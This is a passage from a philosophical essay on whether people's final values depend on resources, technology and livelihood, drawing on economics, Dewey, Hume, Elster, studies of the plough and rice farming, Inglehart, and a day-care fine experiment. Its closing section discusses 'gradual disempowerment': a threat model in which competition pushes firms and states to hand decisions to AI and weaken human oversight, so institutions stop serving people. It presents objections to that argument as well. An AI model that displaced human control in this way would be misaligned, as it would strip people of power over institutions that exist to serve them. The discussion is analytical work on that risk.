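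### The Catholic critique of the technocratic paradigm

The Catholic Church has made a related criticism part of its teaching. In his encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), Pope Francis praised what technology has done for medicine, engineering and communications, but warned against a "technocratic paradigm", an outlook in which people treat whatever they encounter as an object to master and use. He thought this outlook tends to dominate economics and politics as well as engineering. He also wrote that the products of technology are not neutral, because they shape how people live in ways that suit powerful groups.

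*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence from two Vatican departments, applies the criticism to the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. It warns that people who hold this belief often set aside human dignity and fraternity for the sake of efficiency. The note bases a person's worth on being created in the image of God, not on skill or achievement.

Francis agreed with Ellul about how far the technical outlook has spread, and with Feenberg about whose interests it serves. But he was more hopeful than Ellul, and said that people are free to limit technology and direct it towards a better kind of progress. His example was cooperatives of small producers that adopt less polluting methods and a less consumerist way of life. Such cooperatives are also evidence that the technical outlook does not govern everything.

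Feenberg doubts that spiritual renewal can reform technology, because when people set principle against practicality, practicality predictably wins. The cooperatives partly answer this doubt, because their members changed how they produce things as well as what they believe. People who do not share the theology can still accept that nobody should lose their dignity for efficiency. But this is a constraint and may secure only the minimum. A city that accepted it could not abandon the patients on the outlying bus route, but would still have to decide how often their bus should run.

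## Whether values depend on the resources available

How often the outlying bus runs depends partly on how many buses the city can afford. It is less clear whether the city's resources also affect how much its citizens value access to the clinic, or whether they value it at all. If resources do have this effect, people cannot first decide what a bus network is for and then look for the means to run it, because the means they already have will have influenced their decision.

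### Choices, priorities and final values

Suppose a town becomes poorer and its people go to fewer concerts. They may care about music as much as before but be unable to afford tickets, so only their choices have changed. They may have decided to put heating before music when they can't afford both, which is a change in their priorities. Or they may have stopped caring about music for its own sake, which is a change in their final values.

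Only a change in final values would count against the view that they are independent of resources. A person's priorities can change while their final values stay the same, because the importance of one more concert or warm evening may depend on how many of each they already have. Resources here include money, time, skill and technology, but not intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is the separate claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

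### A household that never changes its preferences

A household spends the first 80 of its income on basic food and divides the rest equally between more food and art. With an income *m* of at least 80, it therefore spends (*m* − 80)/2 on art.

| Income | Basic food | More food | Art | Share of income spent on art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 200 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 30% |
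| 500 | 80 | 210 | 210 | 42% |

The household followed the same rule throughout, but someone who saw only its spending at 100 and at 500 might conclude that wealth had made the family love art.

The household's priorities can change too. It would follow this rule if it refused to go below 80 of food and otherwise ranked outcomes by multiplying its extra food by its art. Suppose somebody offers it 50 of art for 15 of food. With an income of 100, the household has 90 of food and refuses, because the exchange would leave it with 75. With an income of 500, it accepts, because the exchange raises its score from 210 × 210 = 44,100 to 195 × 260 = 50,700. The household puts food before art when it is poor but not when it is rich, although its preferences are the same.

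### Stigler and Becker on stable tastes

The household example shows only that fixed preferences can produce such changes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) proposed that fixed preferences can explain widespread and persistent behaviour in general. The title is a Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker took it to mean that people have no more reason to argue over tastes than over the Rocky Mountains, since both are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. The saying is usually taken as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be a matter of taste. On Stigler and Becker's view, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

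Stigler and Becker had to explain cases in which tastes seem to change, such as Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. In their theory, people combine goods, time and skill to produce the things they want. They use concert tickets and records, for example, to produce music appreciation, and don't want the tickets or records as such. Each thing produced this way has a "shadow price", which is the value of the goods and time the household needs to produce a little more of it.

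For example, suppose a listener values her time at $20 an hour and needs two hours of music to get a certain amount of appreciation. Leaving aside the tickets, that appreciation costs her $40. If practice later lets her get as much from one hour, the cost falls to $20, and she will want more. Her tastes are the same, but her skill has made music appreciation cheaper.

Heroin works the other way, because each use reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria. Euphoria becomes more expensive, and a user who insists on nearly as much of it has to take more heroin. Stigler and Becker predicted from this contrast that a tax should have little effect on how much addicts use if the addiction is harmful, and a large effect if it is beneficial.

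Stigler and Becker's explanation of fashion resembles the household example. A person's social distinction comes partly from her surroundings and partly from her own efforts, such as buying fashionable clothes. If her surroundings supply 80 units out of 100 and she wants 10 per cent more distinction when she becomes richer, she has to raise her own contribution from 20 to 30, an increase of half. Fashion will then look like a special passion of the rich. Stigler and Becker expected wealthy countries to pay more attention to fashion than poor ones even if tastes were identical.

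They admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked economists to judge it by its usefulness. That is a reasonable defence of a research method, but a method can be useful even if its assumptions are false. An economist can also nearly always suppose that some unobserved factor, such as skill, has changed. Without independent evidence of that change, the claim that tastes have stayed the same is true only by definition.

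The tastes that Stigler and Becker hold constant are also very general. A woman who had never heard a string quartet at twenty may love quartets for their own sake at forty. On their account, she always had a taste for music appreciation and has since acquired the skill. But at twenty she had only a disposition to enjoy quartets once she knew how to listen to them, and did not yet value them. Her tastes can therefore be stable in Stigler and Becker's sense while her final values change.

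### Dewey on what ends cost

The American philosopher John Dewey argued against the idea that people first settle their ends and then look only for means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used a story from Charles Lamb's *A Dissertation upon Roast Pig*, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down another house whenever they want more. Dewey argued that if the value of an end did not depend on the means, this would not be absurd, because the people get the pork they want.

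But the villagers also value their houses, and they could have roasted the pig over a small fire. Someone who gives pork and houses fixed values can explain why burning down a house to roast a pig is absurd just as well as Dewey can. The story shows that people should consider what they would lose before pursuing an end, but not that the loss changes how good the pork is. A critic could say that Dewey has confused a goal with the plan for reaching it.

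The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains Dewey's view with the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance. Once she realises she could be badly hurt, getting to the lake seems less attractive to her. Dewey would say she has revised her end. Yet if somebody built a proper bridge the next day, she would presumably cross it, so the ditch seems to have changed her choice but not her end.

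Another of the encyclopedia's examples gives Dewey more support. A man who normally puts low price and durability before style needs a suit for job interviews. He gives style more weight because a good impression could get him a better-paid job. This changes his priorities, and Dewey thought that such deliberation can also change what people directly like. If the man still cares about style after he has the job and has nobody left to impress, he has acquired a new final value through a process that began with his need for money. This is a believable account of how resources could affect final values, but it isn't evidence of how often they do.

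Dewey accepted that deliberation has to stop somewhere, at "the brute act of holding something dear". The man in the shop does not ask whether a job is worth having, although he may ask that on another occasion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Dewey's position, some values can stay fixed in any one decision, but no value is permanently exempt from revision.

Dewey's argument also bears on separation in thought. A city council may promise "adequate" access before it knows what buses cost. If it then learns that it can afford an hourly service but not a half-hourly one, it may settle on a bus every hour within half a mile of every home. The budget influenced this target, but the council can state it without mentioning money. Dewey's reasons for counting costs support setting a target in this way, but not defining adequate access as whatever the city can afford, because the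 council could not then say that its budget was too small.

### Hume on scarcity and justice

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that justice, by which he chiefly meant respect for property, is useful only when goods are moderately scarce. If nature gave everyone as much as they could want of everything, nobody would need to divide things into mine and yours, just as nobody divides up the air. When goods are so scarce that people will die, as after a shipwreck, survivors may take what they need regardless of who owns it. Rules of property are useful between these extremes, where there is enough to live on if people keep to the rules.

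A bus can illustrate all three conditions. When it is half empty, nobody needs a rule about who may sit down. When it is crowded, a rule that gives seats to frail passengers is useful. If it is the last bus out of a flooded town, the driver should take whoever is there without checking tickets.

Hume thought that the whole merit of justice lay in its usefulness to society. He therefore did not treat it as a final value, and its dependence on scarcity does not show that final values depend on scarcity. Somebody who values fairness for its own sake can also accept his examples. On the half-empty bus she has no occasion to act on that value, but she still holds it and will act on it when the bus fills up. In the flood she gives lives priority over property. Plenty would not remove every question of justice in the modern sense, since a society in which nobody lacked anything could still convict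 an innocent man.

Hume claims that people who had always lived in plenty would never have thought of justice. This is a harder point for anyone who thinks values are independent of resources. If Hume is right, a person who values fair shares for their own sake today does so because of past scarcity. She could still keep that value if the scarcity ended, so it depends on past rather than present resources.

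### Preferences that adapt to what is possible

The strongest argument that resources can change final values comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster used the fable to discuss adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing, to fit what they can get. He contrasted them with the deliberate efforts that some people make, following Stoic or Buddhist teaching, to want less.

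Strictly speaking, the fox in the fable changes a belief. He comes to think these grapes are sour, but he would presumably still enjoy a sweet one. To change his final values, he would have to stop caring for sweet grapes.

The same distinctions apply to a resident of the outlying district who has no evening bus. She may want to see her friends in the evening but stay at home because she cannot reach them. She may have decided that an early night matters more. Or the lack of a bus may have changed one of her final values, so that she no longer cares about her friends' company, which she once valued for its own sake.

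Stigler and Becker could reply that she has merely lost touch with people and lost the habit of going out, so an evening with friends now takes more effort. That is probably true of many people in her position, but it leaves out the fox's motive. It is painful to want something one cannot have, and a person who stops wanting it is spared the pain. This gives adaptive preferences a cause unrelated to skill or effort.

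Elster was mainly criticising the utilitarian view that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the bus agency surveys the outlying district and the residents say they have no use for an evening service, it may conclude that the present timetable serves them well. But the residents may be content only because they have come to expect little after years of poor service. The agency would then be treating an effect of its timetable as independent evidence that the timetable is good.

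Not every adaptive preference is a mistake. A man who is too old to become a professional dancer may be better off coming to care about something else. The resident's case is different because the city could run the bus.

### New means and new duties

Miller argues that technology changes what people owe to one another. In the early years of the modern Olympics, judges decided sprint races by eye, but soon after photo-finish cameras became available, officials had to use them. Nobody expects a responsible person to do more than is practicable, so when something becomes practicable, it may also become a duty.

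The new duty follows from a value the judges already held. They had always wanted to give the medal to the runner who finished first, and the camera let them do this more accurately. Similarly, nobody could blame a bus agency for failing to carry wheelchair users when no bus had a ramp. Once ramps are available at a reasonable price, an agency that already claims to serve everyone ought to fit them. Such duties also depend on cost, so the organisers of a village sports day are not obliged to buy a photo-finish camera. In all these cases, the available resources change what people ought to do, given the values they already have.

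Miller also makes the bolder claim that technology influences people's ideas of a good life. People think of a good life partly in terms of their plans, and nobody could plan to become a commercial pilot before aircraft existed. A defender of independence can reply that only the goal is new, and that pilots value skill or adventure, which people valued long before anyone flew. That is true of some pilots, but others love flying itself and would not accept sailing as a substitute. Somebody in 1700 could have dreamed of flying, but could hardly have cared about landing an aircraft well. Resources therefore limit which final values people can have, but do not determine which of those they adopt.

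### Whether priorities revert when resources do

One way to look for a real change in preferences is to return people to their old resources and see whether their old priorities return. If the household's income falls from 500 to 100 and it goes back to spending 10 on art, its years of wealth probably didn't change its preferences. If instead it spends 25 on art and only 75 on food, it seems to have become willing to go hungry for the sake of art.

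Another possible explanation is that the family learned to cook well during its years of wealth and can now meet its basic needs for 50 instead of 80. It then splits the remaining 50 equally between food and art, as it always did. That makes 75 on food and 25 on art, the same spending that looked like a change of values. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to find out whether the family is eating as well as it used to. Stigler and Becker's music lover presents the same problem, because she keeps her skill as a listener even if she loses her income.

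The criterion can also miss a real change. The resident who stopped caring about evening company may care about it again soon after the bus returns. Her final values will have changed twice, but comparing only the beginning with the end would show no difference. If people's final values always followed their present resources, those values would revert whenever the resources were restored, and the criterion would never detect the dependence.

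It therefore helps to ask people who are short of something what they would do with more of it. The household with an income of 100 can correctly predict that it would spend much more on art if it had 500. The resident who has adapted says she would not use an evening bus, but uses it once it is available. Her mistake does not prove that she had adapted, since people also misjudge things they have never tried.

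Sometimes nobody can restore the old conditions. Sports officials could lock away their cameras, but they would still know that a camera could settle a close race. When a whole country becomes richer, schooling, family size and much else also change, which makes changes in values across populations harder to study.

A bus agency is better placed, because it can run an evening service for a year and then stop. In terms of Elster's distinction between adaptation and learning, if residents soon lose interest again, they have probably adapted their wants to what is available, but if they keep asking for the bus, they have more likely learned from using it what an evening out is worth to them. Either result would give the agency a reason to distrust an earlier survey in which residents said they had no use for the service.

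## Evidence that tools, livelihoods and incentives change values

Researchers cannot make a whole society give up the plough to see whether its values change, so most research on livelihoods and values compares groups whose ancestors worked in different ways. Occasionally, researchers find something closer to an experiment. These studies measure held values, meaning what people treat as valuable, rightly or wrongly. A difference in held values may reflect only different priorities, so it does not by itself show that anyone's final values have changed.

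### The plough and women's work

The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1970 that ploughing made societies less willing to let women work outside the home. Guiding a plough, or the animal that pulls it, takes more strength than using a hoe. Ploughing is also harder to combine with looking after children, because large animals are dangerous to them. Men therefore did most of the fieldwork in societies that ploughed, while women worked at home, and in time people came to think of this division as natural.

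Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether such beliefs have outlasted the farming. They matched records of how 1,265 ethnic groups lived before industrialisation to a map of the languages people speak today, to estimate what share of each country's population has ancestors who used the plough. They then compared places with different shares, allowing for climate, present income and how developed the historical societies were. The table shows the estimated difference between having only plough-using ancestors and having none.

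| Who was compared | Outcome | Difference with plough ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| 165 countries | Women in the labour force | 12 percentage points lower |
| 123 countries | Firms with a female owner | 15 points lower |
| 144 countries | Seats in parliament held by women | 5 points lower |
| People in the same country | Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs | 10 points higher |
| Women in the same district, in eight countries | In the labour force | 4 points lower |
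| American daughters of two immigrants from the same country | In the labour force | 6 points lower |

Plough ancestry accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between countries in women's employment. The estimates within countries are also weaker, and the one for attitudes to scarce jobs is only marginally significant. The difference in women's employment within countries disappeared in the same survey, which recorded people's districts but not their ethnic groups, and a district is a poor guide to ancestry. The difference reappeared in census data that did record ethnic groups, though not in Mongolia or the Philippines.

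The main difficulty is that societies that already kept women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues therefore compared groups whose land suited different crops. A plough helps much more with wheat, barley and rye, which need a lot of ground prepared in a short time, than with sorghum and millet. Groups on land suited to wheat were more likely to plough, and their descendants' countries have fewer women in work today. If the land affected women's work only by encouraging ploughing, this comparison would isolate the plough's effect, estimated at about 22 points.

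That assumption looks doubtful for employment. In the same data, ancestral land suited to sorghum and millet goes with much higher female employment today, yet such land made no clear difference to whether people ploughed. So the land seems to have affected women's work in some other way too. The three economists say the assumption cannot be taken for granted. Their result held up when they allowed for slope, soil depth, temperature and rainfall, but wheat country and millet country may still differ in other ways.

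The children of immigrants provide better evidence that ploughing affected people's beliefs as well as their laws and labour markets. A woman born in the United States to parents from a plough-using country faces the same laws as her neighbours but is less likely to work. The gap is about 14 percentage points among married women whose parents both came from the same country. A wife is also less likely to work if her husband's parents came from a plough-using country. In Europe, the children of immigrants from plough-using countries also express less equal beliefs about gender roles. Emigrants are not a random sample of their home country's population, and their children may grow up among families from the same country, so the neighbourhood may explain part of the difference.

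The study makes it likely that an old farming tool still has some influence on what people believe about women's work. It is less clear that the belief is a final value. Alesina and colleagues treat cultural beliefs as rules of thumb, which save people from working out the best action each time. Someone who follows such a rule may never have asked what it is for. Rapid change is also possible despite the tool's influence. The share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970, while the ancestry of this group can hardly have changed.

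### Rice, wheat and two state farms

The psychologist Thomas Talhelm and colleagues made a similar argument about rice in *Large-Scale Psychological Differences Within China Explained by Rice Versus Wheat Agriculture* (2014). Southern China mostly grows rice in flooded paddies, and the north mostly grows wheat. In Scientific American's *Does Rice Farming Lead to Collectivist Thinking?*, Talhelm explains that rice farmers exchange labour, and that a village has to agree on when to flood its fields and who will dredge the canals. Wheat farmers need less help. The researchers asked whether people from rice regions therefore think of themselves as more closely tied to others.

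The researchers tested 1,162 Han Chinese students. One task asked which two of three things belong together, such as a train, a bus and a track. Students from rice regions were more likely than those from wheat regions to pair things that work together, like the train and the track, rather than things in the same category, like the train and the bus. In another task, the students drew circles for themselves and their friends. Those from wheat regions drew themselves about 1.5 millimetres larger than their friends, while those from rice regions drew everyone about the same size. Yong (2014), in *What You Farm Affects Your Thinking, Study Says*, summarised the result as more interdependent thinking in the rice regions.

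But northern and southern China also differ in climate, dialect and history, any of which might explain the results. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by comparing people from neighbouring counties on either side of the rice-wheat border. Ruan, Xie and Zhang (2015) still objected to the study's sample, measures and statistical model in *Does Rice Farming Shape Individualism and Innovation?* Most of the students had presumably never farmed, so any effect of rice must have reached them through their families and schools.

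Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, avoid much of this by comparing two state farms in the same region of northern China. The farms date from the 1950s, according to Springer Nature Research Communities' *What happened when China randomly assigned people to farm rice or wheat*, and are nearly identical except that one grows rice and the other wheat. The government decided who went to which, so people who already liked cooperating could not choose rice. Among the 234 farmers tested, those on the rice farm showed less individualism in the drawing task, paired objects by relationship more often, and favoured a friend over a stranger more strongly.

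This is the best evidence that a livelihood can change how people think and whom they favour, because latitude and ancient history cannot explain the difference. It also suggests that the change can happen within a generation or so. However, the evidence comes from only two farms. An unusually good manager or a bitter quarrel in one farm's early years could have affected everyone who lived there, and testing more farmers from the same two farms would not rule that out. It is also unknown whether the result holds outside China. In PsyPost's *A fascinating theory about the cultural influence of rice farming*, Talhelm names South Asia and West Africa among the places where researchers could look.

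The tasks also measure different things. Favouring a friend over a stranger plausibly reflects how much a person values loyalty, whereas pairing a train with a track is a habit of thought that someone could acquire without caring any more or less about other people.

Later work suggests that such habits no longer depend on farming. Springer Nature Research Communities' *Is Rice Farming Still Shaping The Way People Think?* describes research in which newcomers to an area came to think more like the people already living there. If so, a livelihood may start a difference in thinking that people then pass on by teaching and imitation, and that could last long after the farming ends.

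### Prosperity and the order of priorities

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart studied how the growth of prosperity after the Second World War affected people's values. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977) and later books, he used the scarcity hypothesis, that people value most whatever is in short supply, and the socialisation hypothesis, that their basic values mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in. Together these predict that values will change slowly, as people who grew up in hardship die and people who grew up in comfort replace them.

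Inglehart asked people in surveys to choose the two most important of four goals for their country: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose the other two postmaterialists. In six West European countries around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among people over 65, but the two groups were about equal among the youngest adults. When Inglehart followed the same generations over several decades, they did not on the whole become more materialist, which suggests that the gap was not simply due to people becoming more cautious with age.

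Clarke and Dutt (1991), in *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies*, criticized the survey question for mentioning prices but not unemployment. When inflation falls and unemployment rises, people worried about their jobs have no reason to choose prices, and some of them will choose free speech or a say in government instead. The survey then counts them as less materialist, though they may be more anxious about money than before.

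People's priorities can also change without any change in their final values. Inglehart compared the scarcity hypothesis to the economists' principle that each extra unit of a good matters less to someone who already has plenty. On that principle, a person with fixed preferences would put order first when poor and free speech first when rich, as the household in the earlier example put food before art. The socialisation hypothesis is more relevant to final values because it predicts that a woman who grew up hungry will go on ranking security first after she becomes comfortable. The persistence of generational differences supports this hypothesis. But the woman may simply expect hard times to return, which is a belief about the future and not a final value.

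Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, examined answers that more than 400,000 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. Countries' values grew further apart over that period even though many poorer countries became richer, which is evidence against the view that prosperity leads every country to the same values. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. Countries with similar incomes did tend to have similar values throughout, so Inglehart was probably right that prosperity affects values. But neighbouring countries became more alike over time, which suggests that religion, history or contact between them also affects how values change as countries get richer.

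### A price on lateness

An incentive can change behaviour within weeks. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested whether a small fine would make parents collect their children from day care on time. They observed ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents arrived more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres ended the fine after the sixteenth week, saying only that it had been a trial.

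The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the study's weekly counts.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first four weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, last four weeks of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

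Lateness more than doubled at the centres that introduced a fine, and hardly fell when they removed it. The fine may have destroyed a value, such as consideration for the teacher who had to wait with the child, but this result does not prove it.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer that kind of explanation, but also one in which nobody's values change. The contract did not state what would happen to parents who were late, and some may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. On this account, parents learned from the fine that the owner would do nothing worse than charge them 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

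The alternative explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Before it, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not abuse. Afterwards they saw it as a service they could buy, even when the price fell to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini summarise this as "once a commodity, always a commodity". In a related experiment they mention, people who received a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than people who were told nothing about payment by results. This supports the idea that a small payment changes how people see a task, but the researchers conclude that their day-care data cannot rule out either explanation.

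Even if the second account is right, the parents' final values may have stayed the same. A father can believe, both before and after the fine, that he should not exploit kindness but may buy as much of a service as he likes. The fine leads him to see the teacher's time as a service instead of a kindness. To show that he had stopped caring about kindness, the researchers would have needed to see him, for instance, take advantage of a friend who was doing him a favour.

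In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated their study with ten centres and records for each family. Lateness again rose under the fine, most of all among families who had often been late before, and did not fall when the fine ended. Average lateness was higher after the fine than during it, but this need not mean that removing the fine made parents later. Lateness may have built up gradually while the fine was in force, as it did in the first study. There, lateness in the last four weeks, after the fine had ended, was also above the average for the whole period of the fine, but not above the level in its final month.

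*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, examines how robust the original finding is, using surveys instead of real day-care centres. Surveys make it easy to vary the details of the situation, but people who imagine being late do not have a teacher waiting for them. The original researchers accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, so a school that charged a day's wages could expect parents to be punctual, whatever they thought of the teacher.

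### Morris on energy and values

The historian Ian Morris tried to explain the values of nearly all human societies by how they get their energy. *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) opens with his memory of a Greek village in 1982, where he and some other archaeologists met an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. When one of them asked why she was not riding, the man replied that she had no donkey. Morris believed he had encountered the values of a farming society.

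Morris divides societies into three broad types. Foragers, who hunt and gather, mostly reject rank and great wealth but accept a lot of violence. Farmers accept kings, rich landowners and the authority of husbands, and tolerate less violence between ordinary people. People who rely on fossil fuels reject political and sexual hierarchy, accept some inequality of wealth, and tolerate very little violence. Morris argues that each set of values suits what the society's energy source requires. Large farming societies needed somebody to organise hard labour, and women who bore many children did most of their work near home. Machines later made muscle less important, families became smaller, and industry gained from letting anyone with ability work.

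Morris's account fits the plough study and Inglehart's surveys fairly well, but it is much harder to test because he cannot assign societies to use coal as a government assigned people to grow rice. Each of his three types also includes very different societies. Athens in the fifth century BC lived largely by farming, yet its male citizens thought themselves fit to govern as equals, while they kept slaves and excluded women. Some foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had hereditary ranks and slaves. Morris recognises such exceptions and claims only a broad tendency, which is reasonable but leaves people in any one society considerable room to hold different values.

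### What people value and what is valuable

Morris's book includes replies from several critics. In one of them, *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, Korsgaard (2015), whose two distinctions in goodness appeared earlier, objects that Morris has explained only "positive values", the ones people in fact hold, and not "real moral values", the ones they ought to hold. Morris may be able to explain why the old man in the village thought a husband may ride while his wife carries the load, but whether the old man was right is a separate question.

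Korsgaard also argues that Morris's explanation relies on people believing in real values. A farmer obeys his lord because he thinks the lord has a right to his obedience, not because obedience helps the society capture energy. If he came to think that this belief was merely useful to the farming system, he might stop obeying. So values can help a society capture energy, as Morris says they do, only if the people who hold them believe they are more than useful.

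Korsgaard (1992) draws a related contrast in *The Sources of Normativity* between explaining why people have moral beliefs and justifying what those beliefs demand of them. An explanation may satisfy an observer, but a person who has to decide whether to make a sacrifice also needs to know whether she really ought to make it. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) says that biological accounts tend to neglect a feature of human morality, the ability to do something because one thinks one ought to.

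Morris replied that there are no real moral values apart from the ones people hold. In his view, what Korsgaard calls real moral values are the values of someone living in a fossil-fuel society. Her argument does not refute this, because people may need to believe in real values even if there are none. But Morris's history does not establish it either. Korsgaard suggests that people may have some tendency to recognise real values, and that the ideologies of farming societies distorted this tendency. She and Morris could agree on every fact about what people believed and when, and still disagree about whether any of those people were right.

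Studies such as the one by Alesina and colleagues can estimate how many more people in one place than another think that men have more right to scarce jobs. Better data would make that estimate more precise, but would not show whether men do have more right to them. Any conclusion about that also needs a moral premise, for example that a person's sex is no reason to refuse her a job. The premise may be obviously correct, but a survey can only count the people who accept it.

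Evidence about where a belief came from can still weaken the case for it. Suppose a man's only reason for thinking that women belong at home is that it seems natural to him. If he learns that it seems natural because his ancestors ploughed, he has less reason to trust the feeling, provided he accepts that the weight of a plough has nothing to do with who deserves a job today. This doesn't show that his belief is false. If an economic explanation were enough to refute a belief, the belief in equality would be refuted too, since Morris explains it by the use of coal and oil.

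Some values people hold also rest on claims that evidence can test. A manager may refuse to hire women because she thinks they cannot handle the machines. If they can, researchers can correct her without settling any question about final values, and she may then change her policy but keep her final values.

People made worse off by a change in values still have grounds to complain. Suppose the fine in Haifa did persuade parents that there was nothing wrong with coming late. The teachers, who received none of the money, still had to stay late, and could reasonably say that the parents were treating them worse than before.

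## Whether competition and growing ability push goals towards efficiency

Morris thought societies tend to adopt the values that suit their source of energy. A society could in principle keep other values and accept being poorer. According to the argument from competition, it could not do so for long, because groups that spend resources on anything except growth lose ground to groups that don't. Competition is one reason Ellul might be right that no outside value could steer technique. The argument from competition mainly concerns separation in practice, since a group may keep caring about its original purpose but lose the means to pursue it.

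### Growing at 5 per cent and at 4 per cent

The economist Armen Alchian gave a classic version of the argument in 1950. He argued that economists need not assume that firms try to maximise profits, or even that managers know what they are doing. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses close, whatever their managers intended. Most surviving firms will therefore behave as if they had sought profit, even though nobody's goals need to have changed.

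Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The first reinvests all it can and grows at 5 per cent a year. The second spends part of its income on something it values, such as music, and grows at 4 per cent.

| Years | First group's wealth | Second group's wealth | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 50.5 | 28% |
| 200 | 17,293 | 2,551 | 13% |
| 500 | 39 billion | 329 million | 0.8% |

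The table shows how a small difference in growth compounds, though no real economy could grow like this for 500 years. After a century, the second group is about fifty times richer than it was at the start, and its wealth has fallen only relative to the first group's. Relative wealth matters most when the groups compete for something in fixed supply. If there are 1,000 hectares of land and each group spends the same fraction of its wealth on renting it, the second group has 500 hectares at the start, 277 after 100 years and 8 after 500.

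In Simon's neutral sense of the word, competition favours groups that are efficient at producing growth, even if nobody chose growth as the goal. The argument needs four premises:

1. Acting on the value slows a group's growth.
2. The group bears this cost every year.
3. A group that loses its share of wealth also loses the ability to act on its value.
4. Nobody restrains the faster group.

Acting on a value often doesn't slow growth. A bus that gets patients to a clinic may help them return to work sooner, and a city that pays for the bus may grow faster than one that doesn't. Competition then favours the humane policy, but only while it helps the city grow.

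### Institutions that serve people because they need them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that much of what economies and states do for people depends on what they get in return. In the United States, consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending in the economy, and about 60 per cent of its output is paid to workers. Firms produce coffee for people who have money to spend, and most of those people have money because firms need their work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given governments a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

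Their evidence about states includes "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Because these states depend less on taxing their citizens, they can act more independently of them and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. This supports the claim that dependence matters, but other things must matter too, since Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and has remained a democracy.

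Kulveit and colleagues then consider what would happen if artificial intelligence did nearly all the work that people now do. Firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to firms that left decisions to machines, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. Wages would shrink, and so would the taxes on them. The economy might keep growing while less and less of it served human needs. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land and energy, as in the example of the 1,000 hectares. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if each machine did what its owner asked.

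Growth is a value built into competitive economies, and meeting people's needs is a value those economies are meant to serve. Kulveit and colleagues think the two have gone together mainly because growth has required people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that people would still own the machines. Wages would disappear, but the income would go to the owners of capital, who could have machines invest it and could spend it as they liked. A small number of owners and officials would probably hold most of the power, rather than everyone losing it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter similarly points out that companies mostly work for their shareholders' benefit, even though shareholders often know little about what the companies do.

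This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is little comfort to people who own nothing, because an economy that served a few thousand owners would have stopped serving nearly everyone it serves now. Both sides agree on that danger but disagree about whether the owners would lose control too. That seems to require either machines that don't act as their owners want or competition so fierce that the owners can't stop it.

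Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument for treating technology as the main cause of social change and leaving out conflict. He says that the feedback loops it describes only make things worse, although people who see a danger often organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues consider such opposition but argue that it can backfire. For example, if governments tax the machines' output and give the revenue to citizens, citizens come to depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them.

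One of their own examples, the tobacco industry, supports Jedlička's argument better than theirs. The industry used its wealth for decades to influence governments and public opinion, but many governments eventually restricted smoking and tobacco advertising anyway. Still, past movements often succeeded because employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers. A strike has little force against an owner who can run the factory without the strikers, so history is weaker evidence here than Jedlička suggests.

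*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also gives a version of the argument that depends on changes in people's values. People who distrust the machines use them less and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth falls. Those who join in want to think well of what they are doing, and gradually adopt beliefs that justify it. Selection would then combine with the tendency Simmel and others described to turn a means into an end.

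### What follows for a single agent

Competition between groups shows which goals spread, but not whether an agent would change its own goals as it became more capable. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, designers could choose an agent's goals separately from its abilities.

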